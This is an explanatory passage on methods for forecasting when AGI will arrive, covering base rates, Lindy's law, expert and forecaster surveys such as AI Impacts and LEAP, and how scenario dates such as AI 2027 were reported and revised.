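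In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run so far. To compare this with research, Davidson uses an OpenAI finding that better algorithms cut the computation needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. The computation needed halved about five and a half times while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. At 4.3% a year, research takes 16.5 years to double, so each doubling of computing power counts as 3.3 ordinary years. With *N* at 300, this gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Davidson's central estimate for computing power is higher because he also includes versions based on the brain and evolution, some of which start counting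 trials much later.

These are his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036:

| Unit of trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combines the units by giving each 30% of the weight and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduces the weight of versions that made AGI likely by 2020. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

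Even with these units, every trial has the same chance of success, as if AGI could have arrived on the first attempt. Davidson therefore tried versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements. This makes AGI less likely in the early years, so if he keeps the chance for the first hundred years at 25%, it becomes more likely in the later ones. The calendar-year estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred.

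That calculation assumes nobody knows how many achievements are still missing. If a forecaster knows three are missing and applies Laplace's original rule to each, her estimate falls from 20% to 0.8%. This is probably too low, because a discovery that solves one problem in AI often helps with others. But it shows that knowing even a little about what remains can affect the estimate more than the whole record of past failures.

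Counting effort also brings back the problem that base rates were supposed to avoid, because the forecaster has to predict how fast research and computing power will grow, usually by extending a trend. Davidson's $100 million case implied that the largest training run would use about 2,000 times as much computation in 2036 as in 2020. If that computation has grown at least fourfold a year, as Sarma and colleagues report, it passed that level by 2026.

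### The ten years after 2026

Repeating the calculation for 2027 to 2036 means counting 70 years of failure and ten more trials. For computing power, the table below assumes 4.5-fold growth a year from 2020 to 2026, followed by either a thousandfold increase over the next ten years (a doubling every year) or a millionfold increase (about fourfold growth every year).

| Unit of trial | *N* = 100 | *N* = 300 | *N* = 1,000 |
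|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Research effort, growing 11% a year | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| Computing power, thousandfold growth | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| Computing power, millionfold growth | 16% | 11% | 5% |

Davidson had made a similar adjustment in 2021 for readers who were sure that AGI would not arrive by 2025. It lowered his overall estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

The calendar-year figure for *N* = 300 has fallen from 4.2% to 2.6% because six of the original 16 years have passed without AGI. The formula counts those years only as six more failures, even though they include most of the progress that has convinced people AGI is near.

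### Lindy's law for trends

Base rates can also help to estimate how long a trend will last. Lindy's law, the default that Astral Codex Ten recommends for trends nobody understands, can be written as a formula. A trend of age *a* lasts at least *t* more years with probability

*a* / (*a* + *t*)

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. It has a 7/9 (78%) chance of lasting at least two more years and a 50% chance of lasting at least another seven.

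Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* how this formula can arise. Suppose a trend's risk of ending, *k*, is the same every year, but we don't know *k* and consider every value from 0 to some maximum *K* equally likely. For a known *k*, the chance of surviving to age *t* is *e*^(−*kt*). Averaged over the possible values of *k*, this chance is (1 − *e*^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*), which is close to 1/(*Kt*) once *Kt* is large. Dividing the chance of reaching age *a* + *t* by the chance of reaching age *a* gives *a*/(*a* + *t*). The risk stays the same as the trend ages, but the trend's survival is evidence that the risk was low from the beginning, as repeated sunrises are in Laplace's rule.

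People often state the law as "on average, a trend will last as long again", but "average" could mean the median or the mean. Under the formula above, the median remaining life equals the trend's age, while the mean is infinite. Ord points out that the two can't both equal the age. If the mean is to equal the age instead, the chance of survival becomes (*a*/(*a* + *t*))², and Alexander's trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years rather than 22%. The squared formula also applies if the unknown risk grows in proportion to the trend's age.

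If the risk grows exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age, the law fails altogether. The risk to AI progress could grow this way, because progress has depended on increasing computing power several-fold each year, which uses up the available money and electricity faster and faster. A forecaster who knows roughly where those limits are should calculate from them.

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, criticises the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's version of the same formula, which Gott derived by assuming that we observe things at random moments in their lives. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. But the same rule gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves argues that learning something's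 age only rules out shorter lifetimes, and that the probability of each longer lifetime depends on what we already know about things of that kind.

People also don't consider the AI trend at a random moment, since many became interested because progress had recently been fast. One commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* argues that if the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of them will ask when it will arrive during the last doubling, so AGI is probably close. This seems a poor way to choose a date, because a surge of interest would bring the forecast forward even if AI had not improved.

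The result also depends on when the trend began. If it began with AlexNet in 2012, the chance of it ending within two years is about 12%. If the trend is instead the faster growth in time horizons since about 2024, the chance is around 40%. A trend can also end by speeding up, so none of these figures is the chance that AI progress will stall.

### The reference-class problem

Lindy's law gives very different dates for AGI depending on what we apply it to. The world has gone 70 years since Dartmouth without AGI, so the chance of AGI arriving within the next four years is 4/74, or about 5%. But the seven-year-old trend in AI progress has a 7/11 chance, or 64%, of lasting another four years. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would reach 125 work-years in about that time. Someone who thinks that horizon is enough for AGI could therefore defend a 64% chance of AGI by the end of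 2030.

Both calculations are correct. They differ because AGI belongs to many reference classes, and we can't determine from the data which to use. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested several others, including hard business problems, the time it takes to turn the idea for a technology into a working one, and ancient ambitions such as immortality, cheap gold from lead and flying to the moon. People have achieved only some of these, and a forecaster who already thinks AGI is near will find the moon landing a better comparison than immortality.

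*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (Epoch AI, 2022), an illustrated guide to the report, says that the choice of reference classes makes a very big difference to the conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy went further, arguing that AI research has no clear "first trial" and that the framework is useless.

Davidson's first-year chances run from 1/3,000 to 1/50, which correspond to a 0.5% to 12% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. The range is wide, but a forecaster who accepts it can't call AGI by 2036 practically impossible, and she needs other evidence to call it likely.

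### Whether current AI outweighs the base rate

Davidson imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only annual figures on research and computing power, along with the news that nobody had built AGI. He asked what that person should believe about when AGI would arrive, deliberately leaving out what AI systems could do. He said such an estimate isn't useful when much better evidence is available, just as nobody needs a base rate for the next iPhone once its release date is public.

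In 2021 he thought the missing evidence made AGI in the next few years less likely, because AI was far from matching people at tasks such as writing a novel or doing scientific research. That argument is weaker now that AI systems prove major theorems and do part of the research at AI companies.

With *N* at 300, counting by calendar years gives a 2.6% chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036, or odds of about 1 to 37. To raise this to an even chance, new evidence would have to be about 37 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as it is otherwise. If we count by computing power instead of calendar years, and expect it to grow a millionfold, a factor of about eight is enough. But that base rate already includes the growth in computing power, so we can't count the growth again as new evidence.

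Suppose AI that can finish a week-long programming task in 2026 is almost certain to exist if AGI will arrive by 2036, but has only a 1-in-40 chance of existing if AGI will arrive later or never. Seeing such AI would then raise a forecaster's estimate of AGI by 2036 from a base rate of 2.6% to roughly an even chance. Someone who thinks a central idea is still missing could reply that such AI might well exist decades before AGI. If she considers it only three times as likely when AGI is near, her estimate rises from 2.6% to about 7.5%. The two forecasters can agree on the base rate and everything AI can do today, but disagree about how surprising today's AI would be if AGI were still far away.

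Ord concludes in *The Lindy Effect* that a Lindy estimate is a good start when we know little, but may become less accurate than other methods as we learn more. His own forecast for AI relies on much more than a base rate. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science. Yet in *Broad Timelines*, Ord thinks there isn't enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world.

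Evidence that AGI is fairly near may also do little to show which year it will arrive. The calendar-year chance for 2027 is 1 in 370. To raise that to the roughly even chance that Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI before 2028, the evidence has to be 369 times as likely if such a system arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't. The second case includes worlds where it arrives in 2029 or 2032, and in many of those, AI at the end of 2026 would look much as it does now.

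## Surveys of experts and forecasters

Forecasters who use models or base rates often adjust the result by hand for what the calculation leaves out. A survey consists entirely of such judgment. Elicitation, a structured method of obtaining probability judgments from people, could answer the charge of static analysis because respondents can consider causes that a trend line omits, such as a coming law, an electricity shortage or a promising idea that few people have heard of. But others can't observe this reasoning, and a respondent may only have extended a trend in their head. That date would have the same weakness as one read off a chart and would be harder to check.

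### How answers become a date

The organisers of a survey choose whom to ask, how to define the milestone, and whether to ask for years or probabilities. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents name the years by which AGI has, say, a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-years version, they give the chance that it will exist in, say, ten or twenty years. People tend to put AI later in the fixed-years version, although both versions describe the same curve of probability over time.

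Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 10% chance within ten years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40. She hasn't said when the chance reaches 50%, so the analyst has to extrapolate her median date from her opinions, much as a trend forecast extrapolates from test scores. A constant chance of just under 1.1% a year comes within a percentage point of all three answers and reaches 50% after 64 years. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, fits just as closely but reaches 50% after 72 years. The first curve reaches 80% after about 150 years and the second after about 260.

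AI Impacts, which runs the longest series of these surveys, combines the curves by averaging respondents' probabilities for each year. Its headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%, which needn't be a date a typical respondent would give. Suppose 51 of 100 researchers are sure that AGI will exist by 2035, and 49 are sure that it won't exist before 2100. The average passes 50% by 2035. If two of the 51 change sides, it doesn't pass 50% until after 2100. Real opinions are less divided, but when the combined curve is fairly flat around 50%, a small change in the answers can move the headline date by many years.

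### The surveys up to 2023

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early poll in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Some respondents had attended conferences on AGI and may have expected it sooner than most AI researchers did.

AI Impacts began its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016. It surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues, so the organisers don't have to judge each person's expertise. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines its main milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents leave out tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and consider feasibility, not adoption.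 They also assume that science continues without major disruption, so the question holds some causes of progress constant.

The table gives the year by which each combined forecast reached a 50% probability. The last column covers "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
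|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved only two years earlier between the first two rounds of the AI Impacts survey. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) says the forecast became about eight years shorter, because the wait fell from 45 years to 37, but six of those years had passed between the rounds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 that gave a similar date, 2060, for a slightly different milestone.

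The date then moved much further in little more than a year. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that it moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two. If researchers had only been extending the growth in computing power, which was steady throughout, their dates should have moved more evenly. They seem instead to have reacted to what they had seen AI do. That is a sensible way to learn, but it means the 2022 date left out a lot that someone following the trends could have known.

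AI Impacts had also expanded its invitations from two venues to six, so the two rounds sampled somewhat different populations. Since it kept almost all the questions the same, a change in wording can't explain the shift.

### Every task or every occupation

A change in wording does explain the gap between the table's last two columns, which was 69 years in 2023. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

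AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked when automation would be feasible. It counts an occupation as automatable once machines could do it better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone employs them. Sarma and colleagues assume that businesses must also put the machines to work, which would make the later date reasonable, but the survey didn't include that condition. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway.

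The order of the questions may have contributed to the difference. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular ones, including AI researcher. Thinking about a surgeon's or a salesperson's whole day brings to mind many obstacles that the word "task" does not. If so, the later date could be the more careful one. Or people may find it so hard to imagine the last occupation disappearing that they choose a date far later than they have reason to. The survey can't show which answer is closer to what researchers believe, and many of them may have had no date in mind until they read the question.

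The gap is much smaller for early dates. Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. Both groups of respondents thus took fairly early arrival seriously, and the wording mostly affected when they thought it would become more likely than not.

AI Impacts called its own 2022 headline figure biased because it left out the answers about occupations, which had been much later in 2016. Journalists and other forecasters still usually quote the HLMI date alone. Anyone who cites 2047 as the view of AI researchers is therefore citing the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question.

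### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts held its next round in December 2024 and published it in 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the shift towards earlier dates seems to have continued. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, although AI Impacts calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

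Before the results came out, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered common criticisms of its method in an *FAQ*. She uses figures from 2023 but says that the other rounds were very similar. That year her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at six venues. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The team paid respondents, typically $50 each, and sent many reminders. It had also asked test respondents to think aloud as they answered, to find out how they understood the questions.

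The survey software showed each respondent a random selection of the questions. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Critics who noticed how few people had answered a particular question sometimes wrongly concluded that the rest had skipped it.

The 85% who didn't take part are a more serious worry. Grace thinks a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. A review of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26% but suggested about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people, and a recent survey of AI researchers by another team got 4%. A normal rate can still produce a biased sample, so her team looked up non-respondents and compared them with respondents. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate. People whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and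 those who did respond expected HLMI earlier. A more representative sample might therefore have given somewhat earlier dates.

That comparison covers nationality and sex but not opinion. People who find AGI silly may ignore the invitation, and so may people who think it is too close to spend time on surveys. Grace's best evidence against such a bias is that only 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and that the median chance given to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% both among those who had hardly thought about that impact and among everyone else. Worried researchers are therefore unlikely to have produced the 5% figure. The evidence is weaker for dates, because someone can expect AGI soon without being worried about it.

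Other critics ask why anyone should consult AI researchers about the future, since knowing how to train a model is different from knowing how the whole field will develop. Grace accepts that the numbers are rough estimates, but replies that policy depends on guesses anyway, because a government that decides whether to regulate a technology is implicitly guessing how much harm it will do. That is a good reason to ask somebody, but it doesn't show that researchers guess better than economists or experienced forecasters, which would take a record of past predictions.

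The answers are also nearly two years old. Respondents gave them four months before the release of o3, and the newest models have a time horizon more than twenty times as long as o3's. Forecasts shifted by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, so it isn't safe to assume that the same people would give the same dates today.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, follows opinion more closely. In 2022 the Institute had tried a slower method, a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The Institute rewarded them for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. In principle, such debate lets each side learn about causes it has overlooked.

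LEAP involves less debate but asks new questions every month, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue it for three years (*Introducing LEAP*). The panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations for their first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Readers can therefore see whether a late date reflects doubts about the technology, the law or the economy, which a median alone can't show.

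The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in the results means that some of them have changed their minds. In 2025, and again nine months later, it asked panelists to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. But the average forecast rose by only 0.2 points among experts and 0.4 among superforecasters, and about three quarters of these panelists stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The change was much smaller than the one between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys.

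### LEAP's date for AGI

LEAP's panel considered AGI in April and May 2026. LEAP's definition limits the system's cost and compares its performance with that of 90th-percentile professionals in 2025, so people who get better at their jobs by using AI don't raise the standard. But the system has to outperform these professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one that surpassed programmers, accountants and novelists but not diplomats wouldn't qualify.

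The medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which each group thought 80% likely. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of answers to separate questions.

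The median forecast is 2050, and the middle half of the probability lies between 2039 and 2065. That range seems to reflect a typical expert's own uncertainty and to leave out disagreement between experts. Across all the questions in LEAP's first report, Karger and colleagues found that each of these two sources accounted for roughly half of the total variation. If AGI dates follow the same pattern, including the disagreement would double the variance and widen the range by a factor of about 1.4 (√2), from 26 years to about 37.

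The panel's other answers help show whether its members extend trends in their heads. When the survey opened, the best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. That is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one about every seven months, which is almost exactly the pace in METR's original paper. Many panelists could have reached this forecast by extending that familiar trend, although METR had already measured a faster recent pace.

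Their longer forecast doesn't continue that trend. If the horizon doubled every seven months from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts' median date was 2030, which implies that each doubling would take nearly three years. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of suitable training tasks. Others may have found it hard to extrapolate an exponential, or preferred a round number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* had already reported that AI was improving faster on benchmarks than most of the panel had forecast.

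The panel didn't derive its AGI date from the programming trend, and it left twenty years between eight-hour software tasks and AGI. Its critics would call this a failure to update, but it could also be the sort of judgement forecasters should make if the static-analysis objection is right, since law, sales and management may depend on causes that don't appear in METR's data. The AGI median was also 24 years away when the experts gave it, which is within the most common band in Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions. That is a reason for some suspicion, though the forecast could still be right.

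In an earlier LEAP question, the Institute described several scenarios for AI progress and asked what share of the panel would later say that each one best matched events. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal, the physicist who had criticised the *AI 2027* model, pointed out that the expected share of the panel choosing a scenario is not the probability of that scenario. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. She should answer 25% for the rapid scenario, even though she gives it no chance. The Institute revised its report. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking how likely a majority of the panel is to agree, but the forecast date is still for that agreement, which could come some time after the system itself.

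### Who answers

Surveys of different groups give very different dates for similar milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, among people who had taken the project's previous forecasting survey. The AI Impacts respondents of 2023 gave 2047 for a similar milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Some of the difference comes from the two years between the surveys, but the AI Futures Project's survey was also open to anyone, and people who follow the group that wrote *AI 2027* are more likely than most to hear about such a survey and to expect AGI soon.

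The leaders of AI companies give some of the earliest dates. In *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected very powerful AI within two to three years and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in three to five, while broader groups of experts gave later dates. Karger and colleagues likewise found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts predicted far less than company leaders were warning about.

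Company leaders know about models that outsiders haven't seen, so their dates may be informative. But they also have reasons to name early dates, which attract investors and employees and make a rival's lead seem more dangerous. These incentives don't make the dates wrong, but they make them weaker evidence, because a leader might have named the same date if progress had been slower. Academics have incentives too, and someone who has spent a career on a different approach may be slow to accept that the current one is enough.

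Ordinary researchers at these companies also tend to expect more of AI than academics do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI would set off explosive growth by automating its own development. Yet 20 of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so researchers can disagree about how likely a possibility is and still take it seriously. With so few interviews, the difference between the groups is only suggestive.

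Anthropic has since made a much larger comparison. In August 2026 it put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report how far apart they were about 2030:

| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
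|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% (of workers) | Over half |
| AI already cuts the time for a task it suits to a quarter or less | 26% (of those who use AI at work) | 59% |

These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. If every employee thought AI had a 60% chance of making a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, all of them might say they expected one, so the 91% doesn't mean that staff consider such a discovery 91% likely. AI could also make one long before it met LEAP's definition of AGI.

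Answers to the question about people's own work are hard to compare across the groups, because much of the work at Anthropic is programming and research, while many other Americans drive, nurse or cook. The Nobel question allows a better comparison because both groups are predicting the same event. The gap there is still 52 percentage points, which several things could explain. People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to join an AI company, and once they join, they use its newest models every day and benefit if investors share their optimism. A survey taken at one time can't separate these effects, but following the same people from before they joined the company would help.

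In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues take this to mean that staff and the public differ more in what they expect AI to be able to do than in how they think the economy would respond. The result supports the idea that people reason about effects that a trend line leaves out, though it concerns what AI would do to jobs, not what would speed up or slow down AI.

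Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median result for US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff, and beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference. Even the lower figure is about twice the country's usual growth rate. Many members of the public would probably have given a much lower number if asked directly how fast the economy would grow.

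## Probabilities in place of deadlines, and how they have scored

Most people who model AI progress or answer surveys about it spread probability over many years rather than name a deadline. The single date usually comes from whoever summarises the result. A wide enough spread answers the weak version of the static-analysis objection, because it leaves room for causes that the forecaster can't foresee. But it makes the forecast harder to report and slower to test.

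### Why the most likely year comes early

Daniel Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI early. Ord describes his early 2026 forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential terms, giving 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for all later ones.

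The curve has a long right tail because the wait for AGI can't be less than zero but could be very long. Errors also tend to multiply rather than add, as they do in the date formula. If a forecaster's central estimate is ten years and she could be wrong by a factor of two either way, AGI might come five years sooner than she estimated or ten years later.

A lognormal curve has this shape. If the median wait is *m* and the standard deviation of its logarithm is *σ*, the most likely wait is *m* × *e*^(−*σ*²). With *m* at ten years and *σ* at 0.8, the most likely wait is 5.3 years, and the middle 80% runs from 3.6 to 28 years. AGI has only a 21% chance of arriving by the most likely date, so a forecaster with this curve should expect that date to pass without it.

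### How 2027 became a deadline

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called their scenario a best guess and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. In November 2025 they added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

The note didn't prevent confusion. In January 2026, eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End* reported that Kokotajlo and his collaborators were "backpedaling" from 2027, and that superintelligence might now come closer to 2034. The article mentioned that 2027 had never been a certainty, but it called the year a "central estimate", which most readers would take to mean something like a median.

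AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists similar mistakes in the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers. Several articles compared the group's old most likely year with a new figure of a different kind, its model's output with every input set to its median. They also attributed that figure to Kokotajlo, although the website showed Eli Lifland's inputs by default. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of under three years. The group accepted some blame because it hadn't published its old medians or its new most likely year prominently.

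Readers can also easily mistake a scenario for a firmer prediction than it is. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team chose what it thought most likely for the main developments, then filled in details that it knew were individually unlikely. He recalls a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% for the goals that the AIs would adopt. If a story has ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%.

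Writing a scenario one period at a time, as the *AI 2027* team did, can also make it end too early. Suppose a project has five stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking 18. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will have the project finish in two and a half years. But the most likely total is four and a half years, and the chance that every stage is quick is only 8%. The team gave 2027 as its most likely year overall, so this problem may not have affected its date, but it is a reason to be wary of the dates in other scenarios.

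Ord thinks most people hear a named year as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, and worries that critics will then dismiss everyone associated with the scenario.

### Forecasts with conditions

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their August forecasts had assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, points out that companies or governments may still decide to limit the pace, which would move the dates later.

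A reader who wants to know what will happen also has to estimate how likely the condition is to hold. Suppose TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows development down and a 5% chance if somebody does, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 37%. Someone who thinks a slowdown is much more likely would get a lower number from the same conditional forecast.

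Nobody can score the forecast if a slowdown occurs, so it matters how the forecasters define one. Suppose a company holds back a model for two months to finish its safety tests, and 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher. The forecasters could say that the delay was a slowdown, so the forecast no longer applied, and their critics could say that two months was not "substantial". A definition agreed beforehand, such as a six-month ban on training runs above a certain size, would avoid the argument.

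Forecasts that hold only "if nobody slows AI down" are also ambiguous, and this matters because people are more likely to slow AI down if it is improving very fast. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a slowdown follows in 60% of the fast cases but only 10% of the slow ones. Progress is then fast in only 31% of the cases with no slowdown. That is the chance of fast progress if the condition means that nobody chooses to slow AI down. If it means that nobody is able to, the chance is 50%. Forecasters of AGI usually seem to mean the second, although events can only test the first.

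### Combining models that disagree

A forecaster doesn't have to choose one model. Suppose a model that extends current trends gives AGI a 70% chance by 2030, a model in which computing power runs short gives 30%, and a model in which a central idea is still missing gives 5%. If she gives the first two 40% of the weight each and the third 20%, her forecast is

0.4 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%

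This figure is the right one for someone who doesn't know which of the three models to believe, even though none of them produced it and it might be badly wrong under the assumptions of each. Each model holds something fixed, but they don't all hold the same thing fixed, so the combination is less exposed to the static-analysis objection than any one of them.

In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their median dates were far apart, but their probability distributions overlapped considerably. Ord thinks mixing the three distributions would be a reasonable approach.

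The weights are a matter of judgement, and no weighting will remove a mistake that all the models share. But evidence can improve the weights. Suppose the chance that the time horizon would reach 40 hours in 2026 was 60%, 20% and 5% under the three invented models. If it does reach 40 hours, the forecaster multiplies each model's weight by the chance under that model, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The new weights are about 73%, 24% and 3%, and her estimated chance of AGI by 2030 rises from 41% to 58%.

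### Which way a forecast should move

If the time horizon had stayed below 40 hours, the same calculation would have lowered her forecast to about 32%. Before she knew the result, her weighted chance that the time horizon would reach 40 hours was 33%, so she had a 33% chance of moving to 58% and a 67% chance of moving to 32%. The weighted average of those two forecasts is 41%, the same as her original forecast.

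A coherent forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. If she were sure she would say 50% next year, she should say 50% now. Her probability can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other, as long as the less likely move is larger. Median dates for AGI often move this way, getting slightly later with each uneventful year and much earlier after an occasional surprise.

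Forecasts on the website Metaculus look less coherent. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that Metaculus users' combined date for the first "truly general AI" was 2049 in 2021, 2037 a year later and 2033 a year after that. Metaculus also has a question about a weaker kind of AGI, roughly a single system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy. The forecast date for that question moved from 2050 to October 2042 and then to January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

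The table compares the stronger Metaculus question with the AGI medians in the AI Futures Project's records. The change for April 2026 comes from Kokotajlo and colleagues.

| Date of forecast | Metaculus | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2049 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2037 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| 2023 | 2033 | 2027 | No record |
| January 2024 | – | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | – | 2028 | 2031 |
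| November 2025 | – | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | – | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | – | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

Two moves in the same direction are weak evidence against a forecast, because even a sound one would produce them about half the time. A shift of 16 years in two years is stronger evidence, though some of the change may have come from new users joining Metaculus rather than existing users changing their minds.

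Lifland's early record is more informative. Between 2021 and April 2025 he recorded six medians, including two from 2024 that the table leaves out, and each after the first was earlier than the one before. If each of the five changes had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would have been 1 in 16. He has explained that his first median was so late because in 2021 he was allowing for a bias towards early dates among people interested in AI safety. In 2022 he also wrote that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

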